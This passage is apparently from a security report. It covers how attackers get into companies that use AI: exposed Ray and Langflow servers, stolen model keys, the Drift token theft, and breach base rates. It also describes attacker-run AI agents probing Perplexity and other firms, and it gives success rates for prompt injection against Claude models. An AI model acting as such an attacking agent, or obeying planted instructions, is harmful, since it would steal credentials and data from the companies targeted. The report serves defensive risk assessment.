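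Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers on the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers run to observe attacks, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or compromised, so the total is not a count of victims. The report also describes the growth as tenfold, but an increase from a few thousand to more than 200,000 is much larger than that.

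A Ray server that isn't reachable from the internet can still be at risk. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a second flaw that let a web page reach Ray on a developer's laptop, much like the flaw in MCP Inspector. The page had to make the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray server as the same site. This worked in Firefox and Safari but not in Chrome.

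Anyscale fixed this flaw in November 2025 and added an optional access token, a secret that each request must include. The token was off by default, which someone reported as another flaw. NIST's *CVE-2025-34351* records that the catalogue rejected the report because the default was consistent with Anyscale's security model. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, recommends switching the token on and says the company is working towards making it the default.

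### Langflow

Langflow lets people build AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. By late August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had put six Langflow flaws on its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The table shows four of these, along with the browser flaw in Ray and a Langflow flaw that CISA had not listed.

| Flaw | What it gives an attacker | Added to CISA's list |
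|---|---|---|
| Langflow CVE-2025-3248 | Runs code without a password | 5 May 2025 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-33017 | Runs code without a password | 25 March 2026 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-55255 | Runs another user's agent | 7 July 2026 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-9198 | Runs code without a password | 4 or 5 August 2026 |
| Ray CVE-2025-62593 | Runs code through a developer's browser | 17 August 2026 |
| Langflow CVE-2026-33497 | Reads files, including the key that signs logins | Not listed by 27 August 2026 |

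In *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the security company Sysdig reports how soon attacks on one of these flaws began. Langflow's developers announced the flaw on the evening of 17 March, and Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit it about 20 hours later. Nobody had published working attack code by then, but the announcement contained enough detail to write some. Sysdig set up its honeypots only after the announcement, so attacks elsewhere may have started sooner.

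In the first 48 hours, attempts came from six internet addresses. Four sent identical code, and the other two reported to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. One of them collected environment variables and configuration files from its targets, where Langflow users often keep their keys. The targeted servers were decoys, so the attempts show what attackers were after but not how many real companies they reached.

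By contrast, CrowdSec's figures for CVE-2026-33497 seem to show a five-month delay between disclosure and attack. Langflow's developers published the flaw on 20 March, and CrowdSec saw the first attempt to exploit it on 19 August. But CrowdSec only began looking for such requests on 3 August and could have missed earlier ones. By the end of August, it had recorded attempts from 275 IP addresses, many of them in a single Amazon data-centre region, which suggests a few operators with rented machines. It could not confirm that any attempt succeeded.

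CVE-2026-55255 is weaker than the flaws that let attackers run code, because the attacker needs an account on the server. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026), one attacker used it to run other people's agents and prompt them to reveal their stored keys. On a hosted service with many customers, the flaw could let one customer reach another's data even if the provider had isolated their programs.

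Attacks on Langflow continued through the autumn. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described attempts against a critical flaw in October. Social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describe a November 2026 attack on a decoy using the oldest flaw in the table, 19 months after that flaw became public. This fits Allodi and colleagues' work-averse attacker, who keeps using an old exploit as long as it gets results.

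AI agents make it easier for attackers to switch to flaws in other products when an exploit fails. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attacker who had a DeepSeek model carry out attacks. When a target's settings blocked a Langflow exploit, the agent researched flaws in other products, including n8n, a tool for automating work. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, partly by hand.

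### From one exposed server to the rest of the company

Attackers have used exposed servers of other kinds to get further into a company. On 10 May 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker use a known flaw to break into a marimo notebook, a web page in which data scientists write and run code. The attacker found two cloud credentials on the machine. An AI agent handled the later steps. One credential gave access to a store of secrets, which contained a login key for another server. From that server, the attacker copied an entire internal database in less than two minutes.

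The attacker sent 12 requests to the cloud provider from 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds. A defender looking for many requests from one address would have seen almost nothing unusual.

Attackers also target the software that manages AI keys. The previous section described hostile versions of the LiteLLM package, but companies also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that passes requests from their applications to AI providers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who exploited exposed LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. In such a case, the company had installed a genuine version, so checking packages would not have helped.

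### What stolen AI access is worth

Attackers can earn money from a stolen model key by running a chatbot service at the owner's expense. In June 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an Amazon key on GitHub and recorded what happened, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Attackers tried the key within minutes. About 40 days later, they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Nearly all were sexual roleplay, and they apparently came from customers of a chatbot with its content filters removed. Amazon had warned Permiso about the leak on the first day, so acting on the warning would have prevented most of the use.

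The owner can lose far more than the thief earns. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* mentions a three-person agency that received a $14,000 bill for one day of model use on stolen keys. At a hypothetical official price of $5 per million tokens, that sum would have paid for 2.8 billion tokens. A reseller charging ten cents per million, the price mentioned earlier, would have earned $280 for them.

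Attackers can also use stolen model access themselves. Black Engineer cites Amazon's finding that the largest campaign its decoys recorded was self-sustaining, because the attackers used stolen keys to run agents that searched for more keys. Keys are therefore worth stealing even if they sell for little.

Someone who steals an employee's AI assistant account can read old conversations, into which the employee may have pasted contracts, source code or customers' records. A stolen key usually allows only new requests. If the employee has connected a mailbox and shared drive, the thief can also ask the assistant to search them. The thief can give the assistant instructions directly, without relying on the model to follow ones planted in an email.

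### How attackers find keys

Many keys are already public. Developers put them in code for convenience and then publish the code by mistake. Deleting a key from the code afterwards doesn't make it secret again, because Git, the system most developers use to track changes, keeps every earlier version.

Coding agents have created another way for credentials to leak. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of these files. About 2 percent of the repositories that contained them exposed secrets, 2,539 in all, including cloud keys and database passwords. Most belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also identified 63 organisations.

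Claude Code configures Git to ignore the file, to keep it private. That setting applies only on the developer's own machine, so it does not protect copies of the project elsewhere, and it has no effect if somebody has already added the file to Git. Scanners for leaked secrets also miss many of these passwords, because they look for the distinctive formats of keys, and a password inside a command can be an ordinary word.

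Attackers have begun to use AI agents to search for exposed secrets. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing, to search GitHub for application secrets. An application secret works like a password for a program, so an attacker who has one can act with that program's permissions inside a company's cloud account.

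Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article, reports that in one of Microsoft's cases, the agent had found a secret, signed in and begun copying data from the company's store of keys five minutes after it started searching GitHub. When one batch of requests failed because of a wrong version number, the agent corrected it and succeeded 28 seconds later.

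The article also describes a test in which GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave the repository to an ARTEX agent that had no dedicated scanner. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, even when the instructions did not mention credentials. One of them was a key that someone had deleted in the change right after the one that added it. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test measures only its ability to find them.

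Keys also leak through cloud storage. In another intrusion, Sysdig found that an attacker had taken test credentials from publicly readable storage. The attacker quickly gained wider permissions, used the victim's AI models and started expensive machines for training other models. The owner may have thought the credentials unimportant because they were meant for testing, but the cloud provider still accepted them.

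### The attack on Perplexity

In late October 2026, an attacker began looking for a way into Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. The attacker wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several AI companies. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) gives a detailed account, based on what Perplexity published.

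The attacker first created a few disposable accounts and sent a small number of requests. On 2 November, an AI agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and two smaller bursts followed the next day. NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) adds that the agent guessed about 28,000 addresses for Perplexity's functions and tried them. The agent changed accounts whenever Perplexity limited its requests, using more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses.

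One of the agent's methods targeted features that fetch a link for the user. Cloud machines can request temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't reach. If an attacker submits that address as a link and the application fetches it, the application may return the credentials. The agent disguised such links in several ways, but Perplexity's checks blocked them all. The agent also tried more than 3,300 possible names for configuration and credential files in Perplexity's cloud storage, but opened no private files.

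Perplexity's agent platform detected the probing in the application's logs and alerted the security team. The team then found one of the attacker's servers, which held more than 10,000 publicly readable files. The files showed that the attacker was using Cairn, another open-source framework for security testing. Cairn records what its agents learn and uses this to create new tasks. In one campaign, an agent created 276 tasks in 19.5 hours after a single instruction. It gave up on 37 lines of attack but later used 19 of them as starting points for something new.

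The files also showed intrusions at two companies that Perplexity did not name. At the first, the agent found a customer's access token in the deleted history of some code. The token still worked and gave the agent administrator control of that customer's workspace. From there, the agent obtained temporary Amazon credentials that did not include permission to use Bedrock.

At the second company, the agent signed in to an exposed management interface on a demonstration system and installed a program that could run further commands. Over 15 hours, that program collected stored passwords and cloud credentials, although the attempts to reach Bedrock failed here too.

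The attacker had the same goal and used the same kind of agent in all three cases, and the outcome depended on ordinary security. Perplexity checked links and permissions, while the other two companies had left a working token in old code and left a management interface open. This comparison relies on Perplexity's account of its own defences and on the agent's notes, which Perplexity warns may exaggerate the agent's successes. Perplexity also believes the server was part of a larger operation.

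Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity with Thousands of Requests* dates Perplexity's public disclosure to 2 December. The company had already warned the two victims on 4 November, while the attacker was still inside their systems.

### From a vendor to its customers

When a company connects a vendor's service to its systems, an employee normally approves the connection once. The vendor then receives an access token, which lets its software read or change certain data without signing in again. A vendor with a thousand customers may hold a thousand tokens, so a thief who copies them can access data at all those companies. Two-factor authentication doesn't stop this, because the employee completed that step when approving the connection.

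This happened in August 2025 to customers of Salesloft, a maker of sales software. Its product Drift is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. Mandiant calls the attacker UNC6395.

Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker later reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, UNC6395 used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce's systems accepted the requests because the tokens were valid.

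According to Google's threat-intelligence researchers, the attacker then searched the copied records for Amazon keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Companies had these in Salesforce partly because people paste them into support requests. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them. Each of these secrets could have given the attacker initial access to another system.

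Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. It later found that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts, so companies that had looked only at Salesforce had to check other systems too.

Drift's language model was not involved in the theft, and an ordinary sales tool with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attacker. But AI assistants often need broader permissions than older tools. The vendor of the example company's email assistant may hold tokens for three hundred mailboxes, calendars and shared drives. An attacker has to break into the vendor only once, so the fixed cost F is spread over all its customers.

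The Perplexity case shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. A customer of the first unnamed company lost control of a workspace in 2026 because of a token in that company's old code, which the customer probably could not have inspected.

### Checks for these routes

The example company should list every service that outsiders can reach, including demonstrations, notebooks and prototypes. It should test this by trying to connect from outside its network instead of relying on what the developers remember. Saglam recommends checking old container images, build machines and long-running notebooks, which may contain an outdated copy of Ray. Any service that doesn't need to be public should accept connections only from the company's network and still require a password or token.

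Closing public access matters more here than updating, since Ray's older weakness has no update. It also resolves the conflict between updating quickly and the advice to wait before installing packages, because a short wait is much less risky when the server is private. A company that waited three days to install the March fix for Langflow would have left a public server open for about 52 hours after attacks began. If a server has to be public, the company should install the fix at once or disconnect the server until it can.

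CISA's list is useful for deciding what to fix first, but attacks can start before a flaw appears on it. Sysdig saw attacks a week before CISA listed CVE-2026-33017 and 12 days before it listed CVE-2026-55255.

Updating software doesn't invalidate keys and passwords that an attacker has already stolen. Someone who copied Langflow's signing key could keep creating valid administrator logins after the update, so CrowdSec advises replacing the key as well. Sysdig recommends replacing all keys and passwords on any Langflow server that was open to the internet. It also advises watching for behaviour common to many attacks, such as a server that starts a command line and then contacts an unfamiliar address. Sysdig sells software for this, but the method doesn't depend on which flaw the attacker used.

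The company needs to cancel any leaked key as well as delete it from the code. Short-lived credentials, which the cloud provider issues when a program needs them, solve much of this problem because a key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in last year's code. They give less protection against an attacker who takes one from a running server, because an agent can do a lot of damage in five minutes. Each credential should therefore also have few permissions. The Perplexity attacker did not get access to Bedrock at either of the other two victims, and at the first of these, the stolen credentials did not allow it.

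The company should also cancel unused keys. Black Engineer describes an intrusion that began with an unused key and spread to about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. For model keys, the company should set a firm limit on use wherever the provider offers one. Wiggers notes that cloud bills lag about a day behind actual use, so a billing alert may arrive after most of the money has been spent.

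The company needs a list of every vendor connection its employees have approved, showing what each one can read or change and who can cancel it. It should remove connections that nobody uses and limit the others to the data they need. The email assistant, for example, may need the mailbox but not the whole shared drive. Where the platform allows it, the company can also restrict a vendor's token to that vendor's network addresses, which would make a stolen copy harder to use.

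Support requests and customer records should not contain passwords or keys. Staff can search for those already there and replace them, as Cloudflare did after the theft. The company should also keep its own logs of what each connected service reads. UNC6395 deleted the records of its searches in Salesforce, so investigators had to rely on logs it could not delete.

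## How likely each route is

Published figures on entry routes measure three different quantities. A base rate is the share of intrusions in a stated set of investigated cases that began by a given route. Prevalence is the share of pages, packages or skills in a collection that carry an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed once the attack has reached the target.

Base rates come mainly from companies that investigate break-ins, such as Mandiant. Scans of web archives and registries show how common malicious content is. Koi, for instance, found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub. AI developers, researchers and contest organisers measure how often attacks succeed, usually against agents they have set up for the purpose.

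The number of footholds a company can expect from a route in a year is

E × p × s

where E is the number of exposures, such as pages opened or skills installed, p is the prevalence and s is the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the example company installs 200 skills a year, that one in 200 is malicious, and that half of the malicious ones achieve their aim. The company could then expect one foothold every two years. Few studies report E, so prevalence and success rates are rarely enough to work out how many intrusions a route causes.

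### Base rates from investigated intrusions

Kutscher reports how attackers got in, counting only those of Mandiant's 2025 investigations in which investigators could identify the route. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the telecoms company Verizon, has a broader count. It covers more than 22,000 breaches up to November 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident-response firms.

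| Way in | Mandiant, all intrusions | Mandiant, cloud intrusions | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 32% | 6% | 31% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% | 6%, including similar deception by text and email |
| Earlier compromise by another group | 10% | – | – |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% | 13% |
| Web compromise | 8% | – | – |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% | 16%, including other channels |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% | – |
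| Third parties | 5% | 17% | 48%, overlapping with other rows |
| Other | 13% | 9% | – |

Mandiant and Verizon report similar figures for exploits, though their samples may overlap because large incident-response firms contribute to Verizon's data. Most of this exploitation has little to do with AI. The three flaws Mandiant encountered most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. The figures are still relevant to Ray and Langflow, because attackers reach those servers in the same way.

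Exploits are much rarer in cloud intrusions, presumably because cloud providers maintain much of the software, so an attacker more often needs an account. The example company's email assistant uses cloud mailboxes and files, so the cloud column is the better guide to attacks on it. The overall column is the better guide for the model server, because the company maintains that server itself.

Kutscher puts software supply-chain compromise under "Other", along with password guessing, server compromise and several other methods. Malicious packages therefore accounted for less than 13 percent of the intrusions, and probably only a few percent. But some victims of malicious packages may be counted in other rows. Mandiant's "stolen credentials" typically include cases where the first sign of an attack is a login with a valid password or key. If malware in a package steals a cloud key and someone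 uses the key months later, investigators may see only the login.

The web compromise row covers drive-by attacks, malicious advertisements, manipulated search results and compromised websites. It would include a fake download page for an AI tool. Neither Mandiant nor Verizon has a category specifically for planted instructions that steer an agent, so their figures don't show how common that method is.

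The order is different in surveys of breached organisations. For IBM's annual study of breach costs, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed staff at 602 breached organisations. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that phishing was the most common way in for the fourth year running, and Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* adds that supply-chain compromise came second. The method may explain part of the difference, because IBM relies on what employees report, while Mandiant's investigators examine the evidence. The sample also differs, because IBM studied only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

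### How long known flaws stay open

Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. That median presumably excludes the flaws that were not fully fixed, which were the majority, so the typical flaw probably stays open for longer than 43 days.

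The first attack Sysdig saw on Langflow's March flaw came within a day. A company that took 43 days to install the fix would have left a public server open to attack for about six weeks.

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) finds that development tools had the highest share of unpatched machines among the types of software it compares. Tenable sells products for managing software flaws, but it also supplied some of Verizon's patching data. This matters for companies that use AI because developers install much of the software for building and running agents.

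According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, Verizon attributes the slower patching to the growing number of flaws. The data predates the 2026 surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities, so exploitation could account for a larger share in the next edition unless defenders use the same tools to fix flaws sooner.

### Why third parties make up 5 percent or 48 percent

Mandiant's third-party share is about a tenth of Verizon's because the two define the term differently. Mandiant records one entry route for each investigation. It counts a case as third-party compromise if the attacker first gained access to one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and used that access to reach others, as in the theft of Drift's tokens.

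Verizon records third-party involvement separately from the way in, so a single breach can count both as exploitation and as a third-party breach. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists three kinds of vendor involvement:

- The vendor supplied software that the attacker exploited on the victim's own systems.
- The vendor stored the victim's data and the attacker broke in there.
- The vendor had a connection to the victim's systems and the attacker came in through it.

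If an attacker exploited an unpatched flaw in the example company's Microsoft SharePoint server, Mandiant would record an exploit. Verizon could record both an exploit and third-party involvement, because Microsoft made the software. ASIS International quotes Alex Pinto, who leads Verizon's research, as saying that the third-party figure in the 2025 edition includes software vulnerabilities because "your choice of vendor influences if you are vulnerable or not".

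In Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20 percent of healthcare breaches, 22 percent in finance, 34 percent in education and 38 percent in manufacturing. Third-party involvement rises in the same order, from 32 percent in healthcare to 34, 40 and 61 percent. This is what one would expect if many breaches fall into both categories, though four industries are too few to prove a connection.

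Mandiant's figure of 5 percent, or 17 percent for cloud intrusions, is the better guide to how often attackers come in through a vendor's access. That share may vary a lot from year to year, because one break-in at a vendor can produce many cases. Kutscher names UNC6395, the group behind the Drift thefts, among the attackers that Mandiant encountered most often in the Americas in 2025.

### Attacks on AI systems in the breach data

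Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and that most intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. The statement is mainly about attackers' use of AI, so it doesn't measure how often they attacked AI systems. Mandiant did investigate cases in which attackers stole credentials for AI applications or targeted companies that develop AI. The statement also covers only 2025, before the LiteLLM compromise, Koi's discovery of malicious skills on ClawHub and most of the known attacks on Langflow.

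IBM (2026) reports that more than 20 percent of breached organisations had a breach that targeted their AI models or applications, up from 13 percent in IBM (2025). Both figures are shares of organisations that had already suffered a breach, so they don't show that one company in five has had an AI system attacked. More organisations probably had AI systems to attack in the second year, which could account for some of the increase.

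IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. This figure is separate from the share of attacks on AI, because the targets may have had no AI systems.

The two most common causes of the AI incidents were cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, at 27 percent each. Attackers can use a plug-in to plant instructions as well as to run code, so the category that includes plug-ins could contain some prompt injections. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that open-source models and vendors' services had similar incident rates. This suggests that the surrounding systems matter more than whether a company runs its own model.

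If Cycode's figure of 21 percent is right, about 126 of the 602 organisations reported an AI incident. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives each 27 percent figure a 95 percent margin of error of about eight percentage points. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that supply-chain compromises were the most common cause in the 2025 edition. The change from supply-chain compromises to APIs and misconfigurations could reflect new categories, a different sample or a real shift.

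IBM puts the average cost of prompt-injection incidents at $5.89 million. Only model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, had a higher average, at $6.07 million. Some organisations therefore attributed serious losses to prompt injection, but the average doesn't show how many did. Organisations reported these incidents themselves, and an average for one type within a group of about 126 may rest on only a few cases.

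The clearest finding is that 92 percent of organisations with an AI incident lacked controls such as multifactor authentication on their AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). Across the whole sample, 40 percent of organisations used access controls on AI. If both figures describe the same controls, about 116 of the 361 organisations without them had an AI incident (32 percent), compared with about 10 of the 241 with them (4 percent).

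That eightfold difference probably overstates the benefit of good access controls. A company that has just had an incident may be more willing to call its controls inadequate, and companies with good access controls tend to take other precautions too. Even a much smaller benefit would be worth having, though, and the finding is consistent with known attacks through open servers and leaked keys.

### Detection and reporting bias

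A base rate includes only intrusions that somebody noticed and traced. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of investigations, outsiders notified them in 34 percent, and the attackers notified them in 14 percent. In ransomware cases, the attackers notified the victim 44 percent of the time, since they need to demand payment. An attacker who quietly copies files through an email assistant has no reason to contact the victim.

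Slow intrusions are harder to trace. Mandiant describes intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for long-term access, that lasted an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an attack, the record of how it began is gone. These cases drop out of Mandiant's percentages for how attackers got in. SecureWorld reports that the organisations in IBM's study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach, about twice as long as 90-day logs last.

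Comparisons can be distorted if investigators trace some kinds of intrusion more often than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary methods cause 900 intrusions and AI assistants steered by attackers cause 100. Investigators trace 60 percent of the ordinary cases but only 6 percent of the assistant cases, because few companies record what an assistant read. They would count 540 ordinary cases and 6 assistant cases, so steered assistants would appear to cause about 1 percent of intrusions instead of 10 percent. A tenfold error is plausible for an attack that uses a permitted account and gives the employee a normal answer.

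It is less plausible that detection bias hides a route as common as exploits. If steered assistants appeared in 1 percent of traced intrusions and exploits in 32 percent, the two would be equally common only if investigators were 32 times worse at tracing steered assistants. Verizon's definition could add to the gap, because it counts a breach only when somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, which excludes cases where an assistant followed planted instructions but left no proof of a leak.

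Collections of published incidents can have the opposite bias. Researchers and security companies publish attacks that are new, and many of those companies sell protection against them. Researchers found the Copilot flaw of 2024, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and SearchLeak, and none has a known victim. A collection that counts them alongside the LiteLLM compromise, in which criminals distributed working malware, would exaggerate how often attackers use planted email.

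Some routes are also better recorded than others. A package registry keeps upload times and download counts, and researchers can examine a hostile package for years afterwards. CISA's list records that attackers have exploited a flaw, but not how often. Planted emails sit in private mailboxes, and a web page can show hostile text only to certain agents. A claim that an attack is rare is therefore more reliable for packages than for email or web pages.

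### Comparing web pages with skills

Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 planted instructions in their search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two other search engines, or about one per 80,000 pages. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about one in eight. On these figures, a skill is about 10,000 times as likely to carry an attack as a web page.

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter an instruction about every 80 days. If it ran on a small model that followed 8 percent of them, it would obey one about every 1,000 days. These estimates somewhat overstate the frequency because they include instructions that did not come from the archive of 1.2 billion addresses. If only the affected pages in that archive are counted, the agent would encounter an instruction about every four months, as mentioned earlier, and obey one about every four years.

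A larger problem with the comparison is that most of the planted instructions on web pages would not give an attacker a foothold, whereas nearly all the malicious skills were part of a campaign to install malware. At most 170 of the web instructions, or about one per seven million pages, were meant to run commands or extract secrets. Koi also counted the malicious skills while the malware campaign was under way. ESET's later survey of 900,000 skills found about one in 300 malicious.

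Exposure also differs by route, since an agent may read hundreds of thousands of pages a year while a developer may install only a few skills. The table assumes that one browsing agent reads 1,000 pages a day and one developer installs ten skills a year. Both figures are invented.

| | Exposures a year | Share that is hostile | Hostile encounters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 365,000 | 1 in 7 million | 0.05 |
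| Skills, at ClawHub's early rate | 10 | 1 in 8 | 1.2 |
| Skills, at ESET's rate | 10 | 1 in 300 | 0.03 |

Depending on which survey of skills we use, the developer encounters either about 24 times as many attacks as the browsing agent or slightly fewer than it does, so we can't tell from these figures which route is more dangerous over a year. But installing one skill is much riskier than viewing one page. Even at ESET's rate, a skill is more than 20,000 times as likely to be hostile as a page.

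Agents visit some kinds of site far more than others in their work, and an attacker can use advertisements or search results to bring them to a page. A few popular skills account for many installations, so one hostile skill on a registry's trending list can do more harm than hundreds that nobody installs. A better comparison would weight each page by agent visits and each skill by installations, but nobody has published those figures for both.

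The routes also differ in what an attack needs to succeed after the encounter. The web page has to mislead the model, while a ClawHavoc skill needed a person or an agent to carry out its fake installation step. Koi did not measure how often that happened, so s is unknown for the skills.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this, broken down by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards in use.

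| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser, without added safeguards | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks |
| Opus 4.5, browser, improved safeguards | 100 per environment | 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.6, coding, without added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, without added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
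| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, mixed tasks | 1 | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, mixed tasks | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, mixed tasks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, mixed tasks | 15 | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's tests, in which an automated attacker could adapt its attempts. The 1.4 percent is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeds could be higher. VentureBeat reports the results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it controlled a computer through its screen, so a single success rate would not describe both settings.

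The mixed-task results come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan developed with Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI institutes. According to TechFeed, it covers coding, tool use and screen control in 28 scenarios, with 1,130 attacks. Anthropic adopted it because its models had nearly perfect scores on the previous benchmark. The new benchmark isn't fully independent, because Anthropic helped design it and published the results.

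The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 than any other aspect of agent safety it tested. By the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials, a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent could still produce no successes in 129 independent trials. The scenarios are also not a random sample of what attackers will try.

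The number of attempts can matter more than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent chance s of working, at least one of k attempts would work with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. In an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. With s = 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100, so real attempts are not independent. Attacks seem to fail almost always on some tasks or settings and succeed quickly on others.

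Persistence helps an attacker, but with diminishing returns. A company can't assume that 15 attempts is a realistic limit, because anyone with an email address can send a hundred messages. Blocking senders whose messages trigger a detector makes repeated attempts harder, but it doesn't stop an attacker who first practises on a private copy of the product.

A model's score also depends on the attacks used, as the replayed emails from Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest showed for GPT-5. A test in which people try to get past a particular product's defenses should therefore count for more than a vendor's score on a fixed set of attacks.

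Other models can be much weaker. The Decoder reports that in the test of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded up to 92 percent of the time against models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Those models are old now, but a company that runs a small model on its own hardware may still have a system that attackers can easily steer.

The figures also leave out instructions that an agent has good reason to trust, such as those in the AGENTS.md files that Forever tested. Making an agent better at resisting text on web pages may not help much if it treats the same words elsewhere as instructions from its user.

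### The routes side by side

The table ranks the routes from most to least likely to give an attacker a first foothold at the example company. The ranking is a judgement that gives the most weight to base rates from real intrusions, because these already reflect both how many targets a route reaches and how often it succeeds. Where no base rate exists, the ranking relies on known campaigns first and laboratory results second.

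Exposed servers rank first, assuming the company has at least one service open to the internet. If it has none, deceiving staff ranks first. Packages rank above skills because attackers have repeatedly compromised packages with millions of users, and many machines install new versions automatically. Planted email ranks above planted web pages because an attacker can send it directly to a chosen company, and an email assistant needs access to private messages.

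"Confidence" means how certain a route's place in the ranking is. It is low for planted email because a few undetected espionage cases could change its rank, and higher for exploits because two large sources agree.

| Route | Reach | Success once it arrives | Evidence of real use | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed servers | Any service open to the internet | High if the flaw is unpatched or there is no password | Exploits opened 31–32% of intrusions; attackers have used Ray and Langflow flaws | High overall, medium for AI servers |
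| Deception of staff by phone or email | Every employee | Varies with the caller, the employee and account checks | Phone and email phishing together opened 17% of Mandiant's cases and 38% of its cloud cases | High |
| Stolen credentials | Every leaked password or key | High while the credential works | 9–13% of intrusions; many thefts of AI keys | High |
| Software packages | Every machine that installs a hostile version | High, because the code runs without misleading a model | Repeated large compromises since 2025 | Medium, as packages have no separate base rate |
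| Connected vendors | Every customer whose access the vendor holds | High while the vendor's tokens work | 5% of Mandiant's cases and 17% of its cloud cases; more than 700 organisations in the Drift theft | Medium |
| Fake downloads and hostile pages aimed at people | Anyone who searches for software | Depends on whether the person runs the program | Web compromise opened 8% of Mandiant's cases, not all of it this way | Medium |
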